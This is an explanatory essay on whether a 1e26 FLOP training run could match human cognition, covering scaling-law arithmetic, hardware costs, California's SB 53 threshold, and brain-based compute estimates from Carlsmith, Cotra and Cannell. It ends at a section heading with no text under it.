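# Could a training run near 1e26 FLOP match human cognition, and what would follow for cost and deployment?

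## What a 1e26 FLOP training run is, and what "human-level" can mean

Training compute is the arithmetic that computers perform to produce an artificial-intelligence model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, take a great deal of compute to train, and 1e26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) has become a common reference point. California law treats models above that size as a separate category. Researchers have also compared large training runs with estimates of the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up, and have asked whether a model of this scale could match human cognition.

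People who ask whether an AI system is human-level usually want to know what it can do, what it costs to run, and whether employers would use it in place of workers. A high test score is evidence about ability, but it provides little information about running costs and even less about the effect on jobs.

### Tokens, parameters, training and inference

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word, or a punctuation mark. According to OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens*, one token is about three quarters of an English word, though the ratio varies with the language and the model. The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with the incoming tokens. It outputs a probability for every token that might come next.

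Training sets the model's parameters. Software runs a passage of text through the model, compares the predicted probabilities with the token that followed, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens, a stage they call pretraining. They then usually add post-training on smaller sets of examples. This often includes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces whole answers and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

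Inference means running the finished model to produce output. A developer pays for a training run once but pays for inference every time the model is used. OpenAI bills customers by the token for the text they send and the text they receive. It also bills for reasoning tokens, which some models generate before answering and customers never see, so even a short reply can be expensive.

### The size of the run

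For a dense model, meaning one that uses all of its parameters on every token, two numbers determine the training compute. Call the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted the operations. Running one token through the model takes about 2N, because each parameter enters into one multiplication and one addition. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how much each parameter contributed to the error, and this costs about twice as much again, 4N. The sum is 6N for every token, so the training compute C is

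C = 6ND

This is an approximation, and *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) treats it as the common one in the field. It omits a term that grows with passage length. That term is small for short texts but not for very long documents.

A given C fixes the product of N and D and leaves the split between them open. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for the best split by training more than 400 models of various sizes on various amounts of text. One of their three methods fitted the prediction error, or loss, L, with the equation

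L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the penalty for too few parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for too little text. Minimising L while holding 6ND constant gives the best split between N and D. In all three methods, N and D should grow at about the same rate, each roughly as the square root of C, and the projections from one method give about 20 tokens per parameter.

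Putting D = 20N into the formula gives C = 120N². For C = 1e26, N is about 0.91 trillion parameters and D about 18 trillion tokens, or roughly 14 trillion English words. Hoffmann and colleagues published a similar projection for a one-trillion-parameter model, which would need 1.27e26 FLOP and 21.2 trillion tokens. They warn of significant uncertainty in extrapolating this far. Their own large-scale test used about 5.8e23 FLOP, some 170 times less than 1e26.

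*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found a best ratio of about 10 to 12 tokens per parameter on other collections of text, so the best ratio is not always 20.

Sparse models require a much larger adjustment to the dense calculation. A sparse model, or mixture of experts, sends each token through only some of its parameters, so the N in 6ND must count only those active parameters. For DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 671 billion parameters in total, 37 billion of them active for any one token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. That gives about 3.3e24 FLOP, and using the total parameter count would overstate the compute about 18 times. The arithmetic holds up for sparse models when the right parameters are used. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied its own version of the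 standard formulas to DeepSeek-V3 and predicted 2.9e24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours, compared with the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported.

The same 1e26 FLOP can therefore produce models of very different shapes:

| Type of model | Total parameters | Parameters active per token | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 20 tokens per parameter | 0.91 trillion | 0.91 trillion | 18 trillion |
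| Dense, 11 tokens per parameter | 1.2 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Sparse, in DeepSeek-V3's proportions | 3.7 trillion | 0.2 trillion | 82 trillion |

The sparse row simply multiplies each of DeepSeek-V3's dimensions by 5.5. It is an illustration and not a recommended design.

How a training run divides its compute between parameters and tokens affects the model's ability as well as its running cost. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their result by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier one, Gopher. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion. On MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 academic subjects, Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%. Chinchilla also needs only about a quarter of the arithmetic per token of output, because inference takes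 about two operations per parameter for each token. The 1e26 FLOP figure alone is therefore not enough to determine how able a model is, what it costs to run, or how many copies a given stock of chips could support.

More compute reliably lowers a model's loss. Kaplan and colleagues found that, with the other factors well chosen, loss scales as compute to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute cuts it by about 11%. The trend held over many orders of magnitude, but it describes text prediction and has no term for human ability.

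### The hardware bill

Developers train these models on thousands of specialised chips, and Nvidia's H100 is a convenient reference point. Its speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *Deep Ignorance* (2025) gives the H100's theoretical peak as 9.89e14 FLOP/s in the number format usual for training, and reports 5.58e14 in its own runs, which used at most 128 chips by the published estimate. Large clusters lose more time to communication between chips. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta got between 3.8e14 and 4.3e14 FLOP/s from each H100 while training its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 of them. For a big run, 4e14 useful FLOP/s per H100 is a fair assumption.

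At 4e14 FLOP per second per chip, a 1e26 FLOP training run takes 2.5e11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. Finishing in 90 days would require about 32,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $140 million.

Two dollars an hour was the conventional H100 price in 2024 and 2025, but it is now on the low side. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) tracked one-year H100 contracts, which rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By August, World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026) reported a rate close to $3, based on data from the firm Silicon Data. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that the cloud company Nebius set its on-demand H100 price at $4.50 from October 1. At these prices, the same 69 million hours would cost between $118 million and $312 million. The top of that range is probably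 too high, because on-demand rates are a poor guide to what a buyer of 32,000 chips would pay. Using newer chips would also change the cost.

Each of these figures covers only one successful run. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) prices the model's 2.788 million chip-hours at $2 each, for a total of $5.576 million, and excludes earlier research and trial experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. The total also leaves out failed runs and salaries. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open 32-billion-parameter model, puts the cost of the model's training time at $2.75 million but argues that a single dollar figure gives a poor picture of the resources involved. The developers had to repeat post-training experiments to find good settings for each base model, and an unstable cluster made jobs that should have taken hours take days.

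Reinforcement learning can add much more compute. DeepSeek-V3's post-training took 5,000 chip-hours, but *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists about 258,000 for the reinforcement-learning stage alone of MiniMax-M1, another sparse Chinese model. A compute estimate based only on parameters and pretraining tokens leaves out this stage, and the omission could matter for recent models that rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

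### A line in the law

California's SB 53, enacted on September 29, 2025, also uses 1e26 as a threshold. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI policy documents, defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers of frontier models must publish a transparency report when they release one, and the largest developers must also explain how they manage catastrophic risk, which the law defines by deaths, serious injuries and property damage.

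Cost explains the choice of 10^26 better than cognition does. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, paired the same number of operations with a training compute cost of more than $100 million at market rates, according to the California Assembly's analysis. In the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53, supporters argue that the threshold identifies companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. The calculation above gives a similar cost.

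Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) calls training compute a useful proxy for capability, because models trained with more of it tend to score better on tests. The European Union relies on the same connection but set its threshold at 1e25 FLOP, a tenth of 1e26. In Epoch AI's dataset, the first model with an estimate above 1e26 is xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, and Epoch AI projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027. California's law requires officials to review its definition every year from 2027, considering thresholds elsewhere, how easily a developer can tell in advance whether the law applies, and whether outsiders can check. Legislators expect to move the threshold as the industry changes, which would make little sense if 1e26 marked a property of minds.

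### Four meanings of "human-level"

As early as 2020, Kaplan and colleagues wrote that language models were approaching human-level performance on many specific tasks. Such a claim means little unless we know which people and which tasks it refers to, and "human-level" can mean at least four different standards.

The easiest standard to meet is matching an average person on a test. In the MMLU results that Hoffmann and colleagues compiled, random guessing scores 25%, the average human rater 34.5%, and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, 43.9%. GPT-3 therefore met this standard on MMLU, though most people have never studied most of the test's 57 subjects. It has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3.2e23 FLOP by the 6ND estimate, roughly 300 times less than 1e26.

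Matching experts in each field is much harder. Human experts average 89.8% on the same test, compared with Chinchilla's 67.6%. Chinchilla scored over 90% in four subjects, including international law and sociology, but did worse than Gopher in college mathematics and formal logic. Because an average across fields can hide failures in several of them, a claim about matching experts requires comparing the model with people who work in each field, on tasks that resemble their work. Exam questions are a limited substitute for such tasks because they are fully stated and have known answers.

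Another standard is the ability to learn a new job as a person does. A new employee picks up the firm's files, customers and habits over weeks, from a few examples and some correction. A language model's parameters ordinarily stop changing when training ends, so whatever it learns on the job has to fit into its context window (the amount of text it can work with in one request) or into notes that the surrounding software stores and supplies later. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models need fewer examples to reach a given loss, which is encouraging, but they measured text prediction during training rather than learning on the job. A proper test would give a system an unfamiliar job and count the examples, corrections and hours of supervision it needed before it worked as well as a new employee.

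The last standard is economic, and a system meets it by replacing a worker at lower cost. The comparison covers the whole job, including checking for mistakes and fixing them. A system can meet this standard without meeting any of the others. For example, firms long ago replaced clerks who did arithmetic by hand with electronic machines that could not read an exam question.

The reverse happens too. Suppose a model scores 68% on a bookkeeping exam where the average person scores 35%. A firm has a bookkeeper who enters 1,200 invoices a month at three minutes each, which takes 60 hours and costs $1,800 at $30 an hour. The model can enter them for ten cents each, or $120 a month, and gets 95% of them right. Nothing marks the 60 wrong ones, so the bookkeeper has to check all 1,200, which takes two and a half minutes each and costs $1,500. She then spends 15 minutes correcting each error, which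 costs another $450. The firm now pays $2,070 for work that used to cost $1,800.

If better software cut checking to one minute per invoice, the total would fall to $1,170 with no change in the exam score. The firm would then save money on invoices, but whether it could do without the bookkeeper would still depend on the rest of her job.

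## Estimates from the brain: Carlsmith, Cotra and Cannell

The human brain is the only system that certainly has human-level general ability, so researchers have used it to guess how much computation that ability takes. Joe Carlsmith, Ajeya Cotra and Jacob Cannell each published an estimate between 2020 and 2022, and the three lead to very different views of a 1e26 FLOP run. Cannell's estimate implies that such a run uses ten times the computation a human brain performs while growing up. Most of Cotra's measures imply that matching human ability with 2020 algorithms would take at least 100,000 times more computation than the run provides.

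### How fast a brain computes

Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a brain can. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, and consulted more than 30 experts. *How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, his 2020 summary for Open Philanthropy, describes four methods of estimating the number.

Carlsmith puts the most trust in the mechanistic method, which builds the figure up from the brain's parts. A brain has about 1e11 neurons, joined by 1e14 to 1e15 connections called synapses. Carlsmith finds it most plausible that a neuron sends out a pulse, or spike, between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 1e13 to 1e15 spikes reach synapses every second. A simple model of a spike's effect on the receiving neuron takes about 1 FLOP, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the effect is more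 complicated. That gives 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. The computer must also compute when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for that, which is also 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s across the whole brain.

Learning and the brain's many other chemical and electrical signals could raise the compute estimate. Carlsmith's best guess is that they don't add much, mainly because most of them are slower, less precise or rarer than spikes, but he acknowledges that this guess is shaky. Scaling up one detailed neural-network model of a single neuron would give about 1e21 FLOP/s for the brain. But neurons are noisy and partly redundant, so modelling every one of them may be unnecessary.

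The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already roughly do. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that doing the job of the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, takes 1e9 calculations per second. Scaling that up by size, number of neurons or energy use gives 1e12 to 1e15 for the whole brain. Moravec assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, but it does much more. Newer neural networks that predict the retina's output use about 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s, and scaling those up gives 1e16 to 1e20 FLOP/s. Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence that the mechanistic range is too low.

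He also made an estimate from the visual cortex. An image classifier called EfficientNet-B2 uses about 1e9 FLOP per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching their speed takes 1e10 FLOP/s. The visual cortex contains perhaps 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons. If it only classified pictures, scaling up by neuron count would put the whole brain at 1e11 to 1e12 FLOP/s. The true figure should be higher, because the visual cortex also helps with movement, prediction and learning, and classifiers still make mistakes that people don't.

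The limit method uses physics to set an upper bound on the brain's computation. Landauer's principle gives a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3e-21 joules at body temperature. A brain uses roughly 20 watts, so it cannot erase more than about 7e21 bits per second. Converting this limit to FLOP/s requires an assumption about how many bits the brain erases for each FLOP's worth of work. The communication method, which Carlsmith discusses only briefly, infers computing capacity from how much information the brain's parts can send to one another.

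Carlsmith concludes that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain, and he gives less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 1e21 FLOP/s. He is estimating how much compute would suffice, which may be more than the minimum. He also assumes the computer has the right software, which he warns may be very hard to create. For a neural network, creating the software means training it, so his figures in FLOP/s have to be converted into total training compute before they can be compared with 1e26 FLOP.

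### From a speed to a lifetime

The simplest conversion multiplies the brain's speed by the time a person takes to grow up. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, assumes that an intelligent person needs about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to go from infancy to peak productivity. At Carlsmith's central figure of 1e15 FLOP/s, this gives 1e15 × 1e9 = 1e24 FLOP.

| Brain speed (FLOP/s) | Computation in one lifetime (FLOP) | Lifetimes in a 1e26 FLOP run |
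|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | 1e22 | 10,000 |
| 1e15 | 1e24 | 100 |
| 1e17 | 1e26 | 1 |
| 1e21 | 1e30 | 0.0001 |

A 1e26 FLOP run therefore equals or exceeds the compute of one lifetime across the whole mechanistic range. The choice of 32 years hardly matters, because using 16 years would only halve every total, while the mechanistic range spans a factor of 10,000.

At the central figure, training runs passed one human lifetime of computation some time ago. GPT-3's training used about a third of a lifetime's computation, and DeepSeek-V3's used about three lifetimes' worth. Cotra did not think one lifetime's worth was enough on its own. If it were, DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model with 37 billion active parameters, would already match human cognition.

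### Cotra's six anchors

Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague, wanted to forecast when someone could afford to train a "transformative" model. Epoch AI explains the term as a model whose many copies, running together, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A model could match people on many tasks and still fall short of that standard.

She produced six estimates of the compute required with 2020 algorithms and called them biological anchors:

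| Anchor | What it is based on | Median requirement (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to 32, adjusted upward | 1e28 |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-scale network that gets feedback over about 32 seconds | 1e31 |
| Genome | A brain-speed model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3e33 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network with feedback over about 9 hours | 3e34 |
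| Neural network, long horizon | The same network with feedback over about a year | 1e38 |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 1e41 |

Cotra put the most thought into the neural-network anchors. She calculated them, and the genome anchor, with the formula

training compute = F × H × K·P^α

F is the arithmetic the model does per subjective second, the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra set F at about 1e16 FLOP, ten times her figure for the brain, to allow for the quality of 2020 designs. H is the horizon, roughly the number of subjective seconds of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. K·P^α is the number of such experiences, or data points, that training needs. It grows with the number of parameters P, which Cotra put at about 3e14. She took K and α from evidence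 on how data needs had grown with model size.

The horizon accounts for most of the spread between the three neural-network anchors. With H at 32 seconds, each data point takes about 3e17 FLOP, so the median of 1e31 allows for roughly 3e13 data points. If feedback takes nine hours, each data point requires 1,000 times as much compute. Handling a customer-service call is a short-horizon job, because it's usually clear within a few seconds whether a reply makes sense. Learning to master complex new skills over months or years might need a much longer horizon. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

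Cotra's evolution anchor multiplies about 1e16 seconds of animal history by 1e25 FLOP/s. She got that rate by treating the average ancestor as a nematode, a tiny worm performing about 10,000 FLOP/s, and assuming 1e21 of them were alive at any moment.

Cotra's lifetime anchor is far above the raw 1e24 FLOP. She first multiplied that figure by about 1,000, a choice she called somewhat arbitrary, and gave several reasons for a large adjustment. Neural networks were already using much more data than a person gets. GPT-3's training text would take about 100 lifetimes to read, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, trained on 10,000 lifetimes of experience. A less efficient network also increases training compute in two ways, because it does more arithmetic at every step and needs more steps. Human-made objects tend to take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to manufacture as their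 natural counterparts, and training a mind seemed to her more like manufacturing it than running it. Babies may also be born with a head start, such as an intuitive sense of faces, language and physical objects.

This put the median at about 1e27. Cotra then ruled out everything below 1e23 FLOP, the size of AlphaStar's run, and lowered the probability of totals between 1e23 and 1e27. She argued that companies could already afford many runs in that range and would have trained a transformative model if it were that cheap. The change removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and moved its median to 1e28.

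Even so, Epoch AI reports that Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5% of the weight in her overall forecast. She gave the three neural-network anchors 65% between them, the genome and evolution anchors 10% each, and the last 10% to the possibility that all six were too low. For the lifetime anchor to be right, either a network far smaller than a brain would have to be enough and learn from feedback within seconds, or a brain-sized network would have to learn from much less data than the trends implied. She thought both were unlikely.

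### What 1e26 FLOP in 2026 is worth in 2020 terms

Cotra's medians assume the algorithms of 2020, and researchers have since learned to get the same results with less compute. A fair comparison uses effective compute, which is the actual FLOP multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a base year. If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of g every year, a 1e26 FLOP run in 2026 is equivalent to a run of 1e26 × g^6 FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

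| Yearly algorithmic gain | Effective compute (2020 FLOP) | Against the lifetime median (1e28) | Against the short-horizon median (1e31) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 5e26 | 20 times too small | 20,000 times too small |
| 3x | 7e28 | 7 times larger | 140 times too small |
| 6x | 5e30 | 470 times larger | 2 times too small |

A 1e26 FLOP run reaches the lifetime median at any gain above about 2.2x a year, and the short-horizon median at about 6.8x. Reaching the medium-horizon median would take about 26x a year, so the run falls far short of it at every rate in the table.

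The 1.3x rate is close to what Cotra assumed. Her main evidence was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which measured how much compute it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 the most efficient model needed 44 times less compute, so efficiency had doubled every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7x a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because nobody could optimise directly for a goal that nobody had reached. She was especially cautious about the lifetime anchor, assuming that its requirement would halve only every 3.5 years and fall at most a hundredfold, from 1e28 FLOP in 2020 to 1e26 by 2100.

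The blogger Scott Alexander revisited the forecast in 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*. He relied on a comparison by John Crox, who had checked a later version of the model, by Tom Davidson, against Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, but it grew 10.7x. Their forecasts for spending and chip prices were close. They did not account for longer training runs, which helped raise growth in actual compute alone to 3.6x a year, the rate they had forecast for effective compute. Their largest error was on algorithmic progress, which ran at about 3x a year instead of 1.3x.

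Effective compute grows about 2,200-fold over six years at 3.6x a year, and about 1.5 million-fold at 10.7x a year. Cotra's median date for transformative AI was around 2052, but Davidson's version of the model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's growth rates.

Alexander attributes the miss to the choice of task. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress varies by about a factor of ten between tasks, with slow gains on easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and fast gains on hard ones. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task. This is a good defence of 3x for frontier AI, but it also makes the conversion less reliable, because an estimate for human-level cognition needs the rate for that task, which nobody has measured. A gain of 3x on the tests developers use could be well above or below the gain on learning an unfamiliar job.

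Models trained since 2020 allow a rough check on the lifetime anchor. Grok-3 passed 1e26 FLOP in early 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. With five years of progress at 3x a year, such a run would be equivalent to about 2.4e28 FLOP in 2020, which is above the lifetime median. Cotra associated transformative AI with world economic growth of about 30% a year, and nothing like that has happened. The effects could be slow to arrive, and half the probability lies above the median. Still, unless 3x is too high, her argument that companies would already have found a cheap route is stronger evidence against the lifetime anchor now than it was in 2020.

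Alexander favours an anchor with a horizon of hours to days, and reports that using it alone barely changes the forecast. On Cotra's medium-horizon median, a 1e26 FLOP run in 2026 would still be about 400,000 times too small at 3x. If effective compute grew 10.7x a year, that gap would close in about five and a half years, around 2032.

His case for ruling out the shortest horizon is less convincing. He argues that a horizon of seconds cannot be enough, because AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours and are still not human-level. But Cotra's horizon is the length of experience behind each data point in training, not the length of task the finished model can do. Language models get feedback after every token they predict in pretraining. If they can then do tasks that take people hours, that is some evidence that short-horizon training carries over to longer tasks, a possibility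 Cotra listed among the ways her estimate could come down.

### Objections to the method

In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passed on reader David Schneider-Joseph's objection to the base year. Cotra adjusted for how much worse human designs are than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons don't depend on the state of machine learning in 2020, so someone making them in 2000 or 2040 would get much the same answer.

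The conversion to effective compute counts six years of algorithmic progress from 2020, which makes sense only if the requirement describes 2020 algorithms. If the adjustment fits 2015 just as well, there are eleven years of progress to count, and at 3x a year the extra five multiply the result by 243. The objection applies less to Cotra's comparison of GPT-3's training data with a human lifetime of reading, which does depend on the methods of the time.

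Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, rejected the whole approach because he did not trust the anchors and expected a new way of building AI to make the calculations irrelevant. Alexander's summary of his case, quoted in the archive page *Bio Anchors*, includes a challenge to play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, but only the technology of 2006. In that year researchers were only starting to publish a workable way to prepare networks of many layers for training. Assuming a smooth rate of algorithmic progress hides the fact that extra compute can make up for a somewhat worse algorithm but may not help when the necessary algorithm doesn't exist.

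Alexander replies that no such break had come by 2026. Ability has mostly kept rising predictably with compute, and Cotra's assumption of smooth progress has held so far. He identifies one sharp change, in 2024, when models began to do much more computation before answering. He thinks it was too small to count as the kind of shift Yudkowsky meant, and notes that it affected something Cotra wasn't measuring. That last point also weakens his reply, because if ability can rise when a model does more work per answer, training compute alone becomes a poorer guide to what the model can do.

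Yudkowsky did better on the date. He thought either existing methods would succeed early or researchers would find new ones well before the 2050s. Alexander concedes that this argument for a shorter timeline was basically right, even though the new methods have yet to appear.

Other critics noticed the weak parameter early. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out that Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers, as Cotra had said. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research criticised the model for using fixed values for algorithmic progress and compute prices, which made the forecast look more certain than it was.

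### Cannell's simpler model

Cannell dropped most of this machinery in 2022. He proposed that the ability of the best brains and neural networks depends mainly on one quantity:

P = CT

C is the amount of computation per cycle and T is the number of training cycles, so P is the total computation a system performs while learning. This is the training compute of an artificial network, or the computation an animal's brain performs over its learning lifetime. Cannell estimated P for a set of animals and AI systems and argued that ranking them by P matches how intelligent they seem.

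| System | P, in operations | Ability Cannell lists |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm brain | 1e11 | Roundworm behaviour |
| Honey bee brain | 1e17 | General control of a body |
| AlexNet | 5e17 | Image classification |
| Cat brain | 2e21 | Ambush, play, curiosity |
| Raven brain | 2e22 | Tools, plans, self-recognition |
| GPT-3 | 3e23 | Many language tasks |
| Human linguistic cortex | 1e24 | Human language |
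| Human brain | 1e25 | General intelligence |

Cannell's figure for the human brain is 1e25 FLOP, ten times the raw lifetime figure of 1e24. He added no penalty for worse algorithms, so by his estimate a 1e26 FLOP run uses ten times as much compute as a human upbringing. He forecast that AI about as capable as a person would arrive between 2026 and 2032, with about a 75% chance of arrival by the end of that period.

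Cannell expected language and vision to reach human level before general intelligence, around 2024 give or take three years, because a smaller part of the brain handles each of them. Chatbots became fluent at about that time. His overall forecast is still open, since its window only starts in 2026.

GPT-4 is harder to explain with P = CT. By 2023 it had passed Cannell's figure for the human brain, at an estimated 2e25 FLOP. Cannell describes relative ability as proportional to P, so the formula, taken literally, implies that GPT-4 had close to twice the general ability of an adult, which few people would have said at the time.

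He could answer that the formula covers only "sufficiently flexible and efficient" networks and learning algorithms. He also described P as a limit on ability and expected that some new algorithms might be necessary. On that reading, GPT-4 had enough compute but learned too inefficiently. This could well be true, but the formula then needs a measure of efficiency that does not depend on how capable the system turned out to be, because otherwise its defenders can call any disappointing system inefficient.

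Cannell does specify one part of efficiency by requiring a network's capacity to be roughly in proportion to its training data. In his table, GPT-3 has 3e12 bits of capacity and 5e12 bits of data, while the human brain has 1e15 and 1e16. Both ratios are within a factor of ten of one to one, so this condition doesn't exclude GPT-3 or similar models. But a dense model with 0.91 trillion parameters, the size that suits 1e26 FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter, has about 1.5e13 bits of capacity at 16 bits each, about 1/70 of Cannell's figure for the brain. If this gap in capacity explains a gap in ability, total compute is not enough to predict ability and the formula needs another term.

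Cannell's treatment of whales has a similar problem. The long-finned pilot whale has more than twice as many neurons in its cortex as a person and may have more synapses in total. Cannell answers that it matures faster and that the open ocean is a poor place to learn. Both points are reasonable, but P accounts only for time to maturity, not for the quality of the data an environment provides.

Cannell's own table shows that compute is not enough. It includes the computers that secured the Ethereum cryptocurrency, which performed 5e28 operations, 5,000 times his figure for a human brain, and learned nothing. His claim is plausible in a more modest form, that a system needs roughly a brain's worth of learning computation before human-level ability becomes likely. A 1e26 FLOP run meets that requirement, but this doesn't show that the run will succeed. A stricter test would be to choose a measure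 of learning efficiency in advance, such as the number of examples a system needs to learn an unfamiliar game, and then check whether systems with equal P and equal efficiency have similar abilities.

### What equal compute leaves out

The lifetime figure leaves out evolution, which shaped the structure of a newborn's brain. In *Biological Anchors*, his 2022 Astral Codex Ten review of Cotra's work, Alexander suggested that this is probably why a lifetime's worth of compute had not already produced human-level AI by accident.

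It is hard to estimate how much compute evolution's contribution to the brain represents. Cotra's estimate for the whole of evolution is 1e41 FLOP, but the result has to fit in a genome of about 750 megabytes, or 6e9 bits. Cannell puts the brain's capacity at 1e15 bits, so the genome cannot specify most of what an adult brain contains. It can still specify a good way of learning, and even a short set of instructions may have taken an enormous search to find. AI developers also search, by testing designs and training methods, and their models can learn from human text, so they shouldn't need anything like 1e41 FLOP. How much more than a lifetime's compute they need depends on how much useful structure evolution found that developers haven't.

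Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, explored what follows if that structure is a learning algorithm quite different from the ones in today's neural networks. He presented this as an assumption and said he did not exactly believe it. If it is right, the amount of data and compute GPT-3 or AlphaStar used is little guide to what a brain-like system would need. Once researchers understood the algorithm, training could plausibly cost less than $10 million. The lack of such a system so far would not be evidence against this, because nobody had yet found the algorithm.

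Byrnes also argued that Cotra's thousandfold adjustment counts human inefficiency twice. Carlsmith's figure is already an estimate of the compute needed to imitate a brain on a computer, which is wasteful. A laptop can multiply two numbers in nanoseconds, but it would take far longer if it had to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator. Someone who understood the brain's algorithm could run it directly, so the right adjustment might be downward.

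The criticism works if the future system learns the way a brain does. Cotra was estimating the compute needed to train a system with 2020 methods, which use far more data than a brain does, and for those methods an upward adjustment is not double counting. Developers today are still training the kind of neural networks she had in mind. A disappointing result at 1e26 FLOP would therefore not be evidence against Byrnes's scenario, while a success would show that a system can match human cognition without learning the way a brain does.

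The difference in learning is clearest in the amount of training data. A dense model at 1e26 FLOP and 20 tokens per parameter trains on about 18 trillion tokens, or about 14 trillion words. Cotra equates GPT-3's 300 billion tokens with about 100 lifetimes of reading, so 18 trillion would be about 6,000 lifetimes. Children learn to talk from far less. A child who hears 20,000 words a day would hear about 100 million by age 14, and the model trains on about 140,000 times as many.

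Words are only part of what a child takes in. Cannell puts a person's lifetime data from all the senses at about 1e16 bits, compared with 5e12 for GPT-3. At GPT-3's number of bits per token, 18 trillion tokens come to about 3e14 bits, some 30 times less than the human figure. Much of what the eyes deliver is repetitive, so this raw count probably overstates the person's advantage. Comparing words alone probably makes the model's advantage look too large, because a child also sees the cup that a parent is talking about.

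A model's need for so much training text may not matter much if it then learns new jobs quickly, but neither its training compute nor its token count shows whether it will.

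## The first models trained near 1e26 FLOP

Since 2025 there have been models of about this size to examine, so brain estimates are no longer the only evidence about what a 1e26 FLOP run can produce. Developers of closed models rarely publish their training compute, however. Most public figures are estimates by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a database of AI models:

| Model | Developer and release | Estimated FLOP | Stated confidence | Basis |
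|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, March 2023 | 2.1e25 | Low precision | Chips and training time |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI, February 2025 | 6.4e25 | Low precision | Benchmark scores |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic, May 2025 | 1.5e26 | Speculative | Comparison with Anthropic's smaller models |
| Grok-3 | xAI, February 2025 | 4.6e26 | High precision | Chips, training time and company statements |
| Grok 4 | xAI, July 2025 | About 5e26 | Not stated | Not stated |

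Only the two Grok models are clearly above 1e26 FLOP. Grok-3's estimate would have to be more than four times too high for the true figure to be below 1e26. Claude Opus 4 could be above or below that threshold, because Epoch AI reasons that its training compute was between 5e25 and 2e26. Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run in September 2026. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* mentions suggestions that xAI had completed a run of 1e27 FLOP, but calls them dubious.

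### How outsiders estimate training compute

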